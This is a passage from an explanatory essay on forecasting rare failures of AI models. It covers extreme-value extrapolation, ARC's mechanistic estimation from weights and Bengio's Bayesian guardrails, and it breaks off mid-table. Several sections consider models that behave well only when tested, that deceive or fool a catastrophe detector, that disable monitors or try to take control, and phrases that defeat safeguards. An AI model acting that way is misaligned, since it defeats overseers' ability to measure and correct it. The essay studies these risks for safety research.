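Developers also want to know how likely the worst of many future queries is to produce unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions ln(−ln Q(n)) falls in a straight line as ln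 n rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set, then extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The base-10 logarithm of the probability halves, from −8 to −4, as n grows from 100 to 1,000. If that pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will exceed 1%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10%. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore give warning of a failure even if none of its answers contained one.

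Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but some large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the test queries gave an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

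Most of these experiments saved computation by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. One test instead sampled at least 100 real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, and its average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Importance sampling could reduce the computation such measurements need. Angell and colleagues used it on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and accurately predicted the worst risks in 70% of the rewordings from the other 30%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets, which makes the task easier than predicting the risks of new users' requests.

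The extrapolation assumes that the most dangerous queries follow the same pattern as the slightly less dangerous ones. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always defeats the safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries would miss it 98% of the time. In the example above, the overseer would then expect a worst case of about 10% among 100,000 queries, when it would probably be 100%. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

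### What the estimates take for granted

All of these methods estimate risk for a chosen set of inputs, which may not resemble those in real use. One request to Phi-4 about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated risk of less than one in a million, but a rewording with the same meaning had a risk of 19%. Attackers will look for such rewordings. An overseer can allow for some mismatch, because if no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the test rate. With c = 1,000, showing that the rate in use is below one in a million requires a test rate below one in a billion, which is one reason to estimate probabilities that seem too small to matter.

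The estimates also depend on how accurately the detector identifies harmful outputs. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, and real failures occur once in a million answers, it will raise 100 false alarms for every real failure. Importance sampling can make such mistakes worse. In the example with "Sure", refusals have a weight of about 2, so a single refusal misread as harmful would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, or 40 times the true risk. Missed failures are harder to notice, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harm that their AI judge doesn't recognise.

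The 3/N rule requires independent runs. Suppose three million clean runs consist of 3,000 tasks repeated 1,000 times each, and the runs of any one task either all fail or all succeed. The overseer then has only 3,000 independent results, and the rule gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. Jones and colleagues also assume independence when they compute the chance of at least one failure as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). If failures cluster, this formula overstates that chance.

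Finally, a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Three million clean runs would then provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophic output over a very broad distribution of inputs, one that gives at least a tiny probability to any input the model could encounter after release. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't satisfy it by accident on a meaningless input.

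Importance sampling would still have to find inputs that convince the model it is no longer in a test, which may be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so a search would return an estimate of zero. But someone who understands the function can treat its outputs as random and estimate the probability of the chosen output as 2^−256 without finding an input that produces it.

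## Can failure probabilities be deduced from a network's weights?

An overseer with access to a network's weights could try to calculate how often the network fails, instead of waiting for failures to appear in tests. Counting unsafe inputs exactly is #P-complete, so the calculation has to be approximate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is developing methods that first treat the parts of a calculation as independent, then correct for any dependence found in the weights. ARC calls the results mechanistic estimates because they come from analysing how the network works, not from running it on sampled inputs. The methods already outperform sampling on some networks with random weights, but they don't yet work on trained networks.

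### Multiply first, then correct

Suppose three independent random bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let A be the event that bits 1 and 2 are both 1, and B the event that bits 2 and 3 are both 1. Each event has probability 1/4, so if A and B were independent, both would happen with probability 1/16. But they share bit 2, and both happen exactly when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. An estimator that accounts for the shared bit would add the covariance, P(A and B) − P(A) · P(B) = 1/16, to the first estimate and get the correct 1/8.

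Now let C be the event that bits 1 and 3 are both 1. The probability that A, B and C all happen is still 1/8, but multiplying their probabilities gives 1/64. Correcting for the dependence within each pair adds 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/64, so the three corrections together raise the estimate to 1/16. The missing 1/16 comes from a three-way dependence, which can't be worked out from the pairs, as with the four-sided die.

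Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called this approach the presumption of independence in 2022. Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 191 cases. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the probability. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes reduce this to about 1.32 times the original estimate, or one case in 145. This agrees well with actual counts, although the argument isn't a proof.

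A heuristic estimator automates such reasoning. It takes a quantity and the known reasons for dependence, and returns a best guess that may change when someone supplies another reason. ARC is betting that whenever the guess is wrong by more than chance would explain, another reason for dependence exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle" (Christiano 2026, *Returning to ARC*).

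ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how analysing a model's structure could help an overseer. Suppose a program that checks a model's outputs reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds in one run in a million, and the analysis shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Plain sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate each condition's probability separately.

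Because independence is the default assumption, an estimator that misses a shared cause will give a probability that is far too low. With a beta factor of 1%, the true probability here would be ten billion times higher.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that specifies the question. For example, c could be a type of task, and the output could be 1 if the network causes harm and 0 if it doesn't. According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for any error tolerance ε:

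- G runs in time proportional to Time(M_θ)/ε², which is about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Averaged over contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, G has as much time as 10,000 runs would take, and must be at least as accurate as their average.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a simple argument from independence suggests that a network's average output is 0, but 100 test inputs all give an output of 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for the untested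 inputs. This is a poor estimate if the network always outputs 1, but the same rule helps against a model that behaves well only in tests, because good behaviour on tested inputs can't count as evidence about the rest unless something in the weights explains it.

G needs the explanation π because it may not have time to find the structure itself. Suppose a network reads 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output. If π includes this fact, G only has to check the 1,024 possible values of those ten bits. π can't simply contain the answer, because the answer depends on the context c, and a short explanation can't list answers for a vast number of contexts. In a more practical version of the principle, an algorithm also has to find π while the network trains, in time proportional to the training time.

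The same example explains why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. Suppose the 1,024 outputs are effectively random, and 49% of them happen to be 1. No deeper reason explains why the figure is 49% and not 50%, so G has to check the cases one at a time. If it can check only 512 and assumes that half of the others are 1, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they contain more structure.

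Overseeing rare failures requires those larger gains. The principle uses squared error, which barely penalises an estimate of zero when failures are very rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a lock that opens for only one combination. A method that matches sampling by this measure may therefore give no useful information about a failure too rare to sample.

### How cumulant propagation works

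ARC's main method, cumulant propagation, summarises each layer's activity with numbers called cumulants and uses them to calculate the next layer's. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, including dependence among three or more quantities that covariances don't capture. In the example with events A, B and C, the averages contribute 1/64 to the joint probability, the covariances 3/64 and the third-order cumulant 4/64, for a total of 1/8.

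Consider a tiny network with two inputs, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden neuron adds 0.6 times the first input to 0.8 times the second, and the other swaps the two weights. Each then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output neuron subtracts the second result from the first and applies another ReLU. To estimate its average output:

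1. Before the ReLU, each hidden neuron has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Their covariance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.
2. After the ReLU, standard formulas give each a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, with a covariance of 0.322.
3. Their difference has mean 0 and variance 2 × (0.341 − 0.322), or about 0.038.
4. If the difference were normally distributed, its average after the final ReLU would be 0.077.

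The true average is 0.056. An estimator that treated the two hidden neurons as independent would get 0.33, almost six times the true value. Tracking their covariance removes most of that error, and the rest comes from treating the difference as normally distributed when it isn't.

Keeping higher-order cumulants can reduce the remaining error, but there are too many to keep them all. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs, 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four. The method keeps cumulants only up to some order K and ignores any dependence that shows up only in larger groups. This resembles the n-way assumption with n = K, and can fail in the same way. The 40 rigged coins that always show an even number of heads, for example, have the same cumulants as independent coins up to order 39.

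Ignoring the higher orders is reasonable in a wide network with random weights. Each neuron sums many small contributions, so its total is close to normally distributed, and any two neurons in a layer are usually only weakly correlated.

### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) analyses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. For a fixed number of layers with n neurons each, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The paper's best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The proof covers the average over random weights, assumes polynomial activation functions, and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n².

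The factor of n comes from storing the high-order cumulants in a factorised form. Without this factorisation, the method only matches sampling. The method also has to treat variances specially. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so small terms in the formulas quickly become negligible as the network widens, but a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink. When Wu and colleagues removed this special treatment and a related correction, the method's error no longer fell as networks got wider.

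The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with the average over 17 billion random inputs serving as the true value. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 1,000. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

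Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that a value inside the network exceeds 3. With compute equivalent to about 5,700 sampled runs, their method had errors under 30% for probabilities as low as about one in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than sampling could estimate with the same compute. The method also outperformed all the alternatives they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than sampling could estimate. This is encouraging for rare-event estimation, but one number crossing a threshold is a much simpler event than a language model carrying out a harmful plan over many steps.

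These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes this to a lack of optimisation for hardware. Better code could fix this without changing the mathematics.

Depth is a more basic problem, because each layer's approximations feed into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers. If K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would make this bound 512 times larger.

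In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to encourage better methods, stating in the announcement that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper. The first round with prizes used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers therefore switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep for the second round, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

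One contestant, in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, measured how width and depth affect a method that uses no sampling. The table gives its squared error divided by that of sampling with matched computation, so values below 1 favour the sampling-free method:

| Layers | 64 wide | 256 wide | 1,024 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
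| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

Large language models have dozens of layers but are also many thousands of neurons wide, so depth alone may not prevent us from deducing failure probabilities from their weights. However, they have a different architecture, and their weights aren't random.

ARC has similar results for other random problems. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) reports methods that match sampling at estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix (a quantity similar to the determinant). Computing either exactly is #P-hard in the worst case. The methods avoid this obstacle because they only approximate the answer, and are accurate only on average over random instances.

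### Why trained networks are harder

Training selects weights because they work together, so it can create the dependence that cumulant propagation ignores. For example, a network might learn to act on a particular combination of 40 features, while any smaller group of them looks independent. ARC accepts that the method would need to track specific high-order cumulants in a trained network. It hopes to develop advice about which ones matter during training, with another algorithm updating the advice after each small change to the weights.

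Researchers have made some progress on a simple case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final set of weights is trained. Neyman explains that the advice can consist of coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and that the cumulants are then infinite sums over combinations of those coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, an estimator has time to approximate the sums by brute force. For less extreme widths, ARC was still looking for a faster method in 2025.

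Wu and colleagues also used mechanistic estimates for training. They trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce an estimate of its average error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

In replies to readers in 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC's methods don't yet work on even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks that perform simple algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

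The advice could be a compressed description of the network. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned without human examples, so the rules of its games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it. But to use that description, an estimator would have to repeat the whole training run. Useful advice would have to be longer and quicker to use, perhaps a series of programs in which the longer ones run faster.

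Watching training could also reveal structure that the finished weights hide. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were similarly scrambled, no feasible analysis of them could find the structure. ARC hopes to avoid this by recording structure as training creates it. That might work for a developer, but an outside overseer who receives only the finished weights would have no such record.

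### Can an overseer trust an explanation that nobody can read?

ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. Only the estimator would use them. ARC argues that they needn't be much larger than the network, because an object whose structure far exceeded its size would be an "outrageous coincidence". If finding an explanation took as long as training, it would double the cost of producing a model. Neyman thinks avoiding a catastrophe would easily justify that expense.

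The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. Neyman defends this by pointing out that some true facts have no short proof. If someone tried many random sets of weights and kept the one with the strangest average output, an algorithm with access to the search could report that average but couldn't give a short proof of it. The accuracy guarantee would come instead from a theorem about the algorithm that produces the explanations.

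Such a theorem would cover averages over contexts and over the randomness in training. But an overseer wants to know about one model and one question, such as how likely the model is to disable its monitor, and an estimator that is accurate on average could still be badly wrong about that. ARC limits its claim to questions that nobody has chosen adversarially, which leaves open how accurate the estimates would be once a developer trains a model to minimize its estimated risk.

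### Which harms, and on which inputs?

Even a perfect estimator needs a definition of harm. ARC usually assumes a catastrophe detector, a program that classifies each output as catastrophic or not, and then estimates how often the detector would flag an output. The detector could be slow, since the estimator would only analyse it and wouldn't have to run it on every output. But a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it. A mechanistic estimate would then correctly predict that the detector would almost never flag an output, even if some of the model's outputs were catastrophic.

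ARC's proposed answer is mechanistic anomaly detection. An overseer who could explain why the detector normally classifies outputs as safe could flag an output that it classified as safe for some other reason, such as the model having deceived it. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has managed to turn this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and it was mostly a low priority in 2026.

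A reader of Christiano's post raised a broader objection: the model's computation doesn't by itself determine whether an action serves people's intentions, because that also depends on the people and the context. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and nobody could distinguish the two by analysing the weights alone. In other replies, Christiano suggests estimating the chance of observable consequences instead, such as something looking horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. If the method worked, that estimate would rise sharply when a model began trying to take control. But it wouldn't rise if the model could keep investigators from finding anything, a problem Christiano considers unsolved.

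The probability of harm also depends on the distribution of inputs a model receives, which its weights don't determine. For example, if a model misbehaves only when a request has two unusual features, its failure rate depends on how often those features occur together in real requests.

ARC's reply is to learn about the inputs from data and use mechanistic analysis only for the model. Training has optimised the model to look good, and perhaps to deceive, but nothing has optimised the world's data that way. For instance, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, an estimator can infer the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output, which can be more accurate than running the model on the same samples. Real requests to a chatbot don't follow such a simple distribution, and ARC had spent little time on the problem by 2026. The reply also doesn't cover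 attackers, because they choose their inputs to cause harm.

Some harmful inputs may be so improbable that even a correct estimate of the failure probability would not help. Neyman's example is a model that behaves catastrophically only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Almost any ordinary input distribution gives those factors a negligible probability. An overseer would need a distribution that makes them likely, even though nobody can feasibly sample from it.

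Christiano separates ARC's programme into two bets. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but gives less than even odds that finding one isn't much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to 12 months.

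## Can a trained predictor stand in for the full Bayesian calculation?

An overseer can also reason about the world the agent acts in instead of analysing the agent's weights. A Bayesian guardrail keeps many theories of that world, weighs them by the evidence, and blocks an action if a plausible theory gives it too high a chance of causing harm. No computer could do the full calculation for a realistic set of theories. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, hopes to train a neural network to approximate this calculation.

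### Three theories about one script

An agent asks to run a clean-up script on a company's live server. The overseer has three theories about what the script does, and has run it three times on test copies of the server without getting a warning:

| Theory | Prior | Chance of a warning in each test | Score | Posterior | Chance of harm on the live server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deletes only temporary files | 60% | 10% | 0.437 | 79% | 1% |
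| B: sometimes deletes shared files | 30% | 30% | 0.103 | 19% | 10% |
| C: can delete the customer database | 10% | 50% | 0.0125 | 2% | 60% |

A theory's score is its prior probability times the chance of three clean tests if the theory is true. For theory A, that is 0.6 × 0.9³ = 0.437. Dividing each theory's score by the sum of the scores, 0.553, gives its posterior, which is the theory's probability after the tests.

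The average chance of harm across the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, is 4%. An overseer with a 5% limit would allow the script. But only one theory is true, and if it is C, the risk is 60%.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the risk under the true theory without knowing which theory that is. Its simplest bound is the chance of harm under the theory with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm. That product is 1.9% for B, 1.4% for C and 0.8% for A, so the overseer would use B's chance of harm, take the risk to be at most 10%, and block the script.

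Let w be a theory's posterior probability and h the chance of harm under that theory. The overseer chose theory B because w(B)h(B) is at least w(true)h(true). If the true theory has the highest posterior, w(true) is at least w(B), so h(B) must be at least h(true). The true theory almost surely comes to have the highest posterior and keeps it if its prior is above zero, the observations are independent and come from one source, and the theories are distinct and form a countable set.

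The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes, and the overseer can't tell whether they have enough. If theory C is true, three tests in a row are clean 12.5% of the time, and in those cases the 10% bound is six times too low.

### A bound that covers every step

An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because what it does next depends on what it has seen. Bengio and colleagues have a stronger result for this case, which they prove as follows:

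1. Suppose theory C is true, and consider the first test. C's prior is 10%, and the reciprocal of that is 10. Half of the time there is a warning, which raises C's probability to 25% (reciprocal 4). Otherwise it falls to 6.25% (reciprocal 16). The average reciprocal is still 10. In general, the average reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises.
2. A positive quantity whose average never rises is unlikely ever to become large. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches a level L is at most its starting value divided by L. The true theory's probability therefore falls to δ times its prior, at any point, with probability at most δ. For C, the chance of ever falling to 1% is at most 10%.
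3. The overseer ranks the theories by posterior and calls a theory plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays plausible at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Whenever the true theory is plausible, the real risk can't exceed the highest risk under any plausible theory.

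With α = 0.9%, theory C is still plausible after three clean tests, so the bound is 60%. After five clean tests, C's posterior is 0.8% and the bound drops to 10%. If C is true, five clean tests in a row happen 3% of the time, which is within the 10% that the theorem allows.

The overseer has to choose α without knowing the true theory's prior. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 10%, α must be below one in ten million, so the overseer can still count a theory as plausible after the evidence has all but ruled it out. The guarantee also fails if the true theory isn't on the list. If a coin is fair but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

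Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with 1,024 theories, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. The agent earned rewards by choosing among ten actions, but too large a reward caused an explosion and ended the game. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0 and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to 1. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. The theories had equal priors, so the guarantee provides no assurance unless α is below 1/1,024. Even a guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions with that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

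### Replacing the calculation with a network

Realistic problems have far more than 1,024 theories. Forty checkpoints in a fixed order have 780 possible direct influences between them, which gives about 10²³⁵ possible dependence graphs before anyone assigns a probability. Scoring one theory can require summing over everything the overseer didn't observe, which is hard in general. Bengio and colleagues list the tractability of the posterior as an open problem and add that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

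One suggested answer is amortised inference, which means training a network once and then using it to answer each question quickly. In the script example, an overseer could draw a theory according to the priors, simulate three tests and a live run, and repeat this millions of times. A network trained to predict harm from the simulated test results would give a probability of about 4% after three clean tests, because harm follows in 4% of such simulations. When the test record is longer, few simulations match it exactly, so the network has to generalise from similar cases.

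*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such methods to build Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories and another answers questions by averaging over them. The paper suggests training the generator with methods such as generative flow networks, which need each theory's score but not the total over all theories. In a simple version, training adjusts the network's probability q for each theory, and a single number Z, until q × Z equals the score for every theory. For the three theories, this happens when Z = 0.553 and the q values equal the posteriors.

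The match has to hold for every theory, including those that training never tries. If the generator misses theory C, it can fit the other two perfectly with Z = 0.540, giving 81% to A and 19% to B. The average risk then falls from 4% to 2.7%, and the highest risk under any theory it includes falls from 60% to 10%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that only trying every theory would guarantee that none is missing. They suggest starting with all the theories that human scientists have proposed, so that the system at least doesn't overlook a known one.

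### From theories to statements

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a more detailed design:

1. A process called contextualisation turns raw text into statements that are either true or false. If a developer writes that a script is safe, the training data records that the developer wrote this, not that the script is safe. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts.
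2. A neural network, the Predictor, estimates the probability of any statement y given any other statement x, written Q(y | x).
3. A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements, meaning unobserved ones that could help to answer a question. The Predictor gives each a probability, and the system averages over the possibilities.
4. Ordinary code, which people can audit, decides whether to release the answer.

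For the clean-up script, the Explainer might propose the statement "the script can write to the customer database". If the Predictor gives this a 5% chance of being true, and puts the risk of harm at 60% if it is true and 1% if it isn't, the weighted average is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4%. Without considering this statement, the Predictor might have answered 1%. A statement about the script's file name would probably not have changed that answer. The quality of the answer therefore depends on whether the Explainer finds relevant statements.

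The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and its training must not reward it for the effects of its answers. For instance, a forecast that a bank will collapse can cause a run on the bank. A system rewarded when its forecasts came true could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts like this one.

### Measuring the harm an answer adds

The guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases its answer with the probability if it withholds it. It uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

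log-odds of harm with the answer − log-odds of harm without it ≥ α.

This α is a limit on added risk and is unrelated to the α that defines plausible theories. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, whereas a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. To check an agent's actions in the same way, the overseer would compare each one with a safe default.

The 2024 bound doesn't apply to this guardrail, because the guardrail averages over theories instead of using the worst plausible one. In the script example, the average is 4%, while the worst plausible theory gives 60%. Bengio and colleagues rely on conservative limits to make up for errors in the estimates.

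Small risks can also add up. If each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds and the effects accumulate, 1,000 answers raise a risk of one in 10,000 to about 69%, although a limit of 0.05 per answer would block none of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole series as a separate condition, which developers must check or assume. They suggest a shared risk budget for all the answers as one way to meet it.

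### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Even a guardrail with sensible limits fails if the Predictor underestimates harm in the cases that matter. The 2026 paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an overall limit. Its main theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Randomly initialised Predictors can be sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the exact posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most their product, one in a billion.

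The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns, which takes 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

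They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a common cause could make the true fraction far larger. If one Predictor in 1,000 generally underestimated psychological harm, about one in 1,000 could make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues expect errors across many answers to move a Predictor into a band further from the posterior. That doesn't by itself make R_shell small, because R_shell is the fraction in the worst band. A refined version of the theorem treats each band separately and would help if training rarely ended in the bad bands.

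Neither number can be computed in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare within a band by searching for them and finding many, but a search that found none wouldn't prove the claim.

The assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare is also separate from the assumption that dependence between outcomes is sparse, because it concerns the networks that training might produce rather than the world they describe. Forty checkpoints in a chain have very sparse dependence, but a network could still learn to understate their risks. Even if no network were dangerous in this sense, calculating the right probabilities for a densely connected world could still require too much computation.

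Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open:

- They state what contextualisation must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it.
- Their theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computation. A Predictor that simply missed theory C would make such a mistake.
- They define safety relative to the exact posterior. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, the posterior can underestimate it, and a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would do the same.

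### Does training make the problem tractable?

Training does much of the computation for inference before anyone asks a question, but it can't remove the worst-case hardness, however long it runs. If trained networks of polynomial size could answer every question about the Bayesian networks that encode logic puzzles, there would be polynomial-size circuits for every problem in NP. Most theorists doubt that such circuits exist.

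The case for Scientist AI is that the real world has structure a neural network can exploit. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, and that neural networks play the game at a superhuman level although perfect play is infeasible to compute. Similarly, the laws of physics are short, but their exact consequences for molecules often take too much computation to work out, so scientists use approximate theories from chemistry and biology. Bengio and colleagues also expect good theories to consist of many simple causes that each involve few variables, which is a form of sparse dependence.

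These examples make useful approximations plausible, but they don't show that the approximations would be accurate enough for oversight. A Go program needs to choose good moves, while an overseer may need to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 10,000. Scientist AI would also have to learn the rules of its world, which are already known in Go. Sparse causes don't guarantee tractable inference, because a sparse graph can have a large treewidth.

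Limited computation could also bias the risk estimates. Bengio and colleagues explain that the network will tend to underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out. They see this as an advantage because it counts against theories with hidden agents that make elaborate plans. But a real hazard can also involve a long and complicated mechanism, and the system might give it too little weight because it is hard to simulate.

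There is little direct evidence at the scale of frontier models. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried these inference methods only on short theories in particular fields, with much smaller networks. The 2026 accuracy argument assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior with enough training, but does not establish how large the errors are for a given amount of computation. LawZero was still developing the system in September 2026, when Canada and Germany committed C$300 million to its work, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

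Existing language models give some indirect evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that they violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. With reasoning, recent models calculated posteriors exactly where a known answer existed, and with tools they could approximate intractable posteriors. This is encouraging for an overseer who can wait for an answer, but the models did better by using extra computation after receiving the question, which amortised inference is meant to reduce.

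A stronger test would be to train a predictor on networks small enough to solve exactly, then measure its errors as treewidth grows and the evidence becomes rarer. If errors stayed small on networks built from real agent logs but grew on logic puzzles, that would support the claim about structure.

### Do current models agree with themselves?

If the Predictor matched the posterior, its direct answers would equal its averages over latent statements, by the law of total probability. Potash designed the coherence test described earlier to check whether existing models satisfy this equality without special training.

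In one question, the model must estimate the probability that a textile plant will close, given conflicting reports from three sources. The hidden circumstance is whether one source, a newspaper, is careful. Based on the stated track records, the newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant closes with probability 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it isn't, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%. A model that gave all the other answers correctly but put the overall probability at 35% would have a residual, or gap, of 0.2 log-odds.

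Potash compared seven models on 90 questions of this kind. For a subset, each question came in three wordings, which made it possible to separate persistent incoherence from answers that merely vary with the wording:

| Model | Mean residual (log-odds) | Persistent part | Persistent part clearly above zero? | Correlation of residual with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
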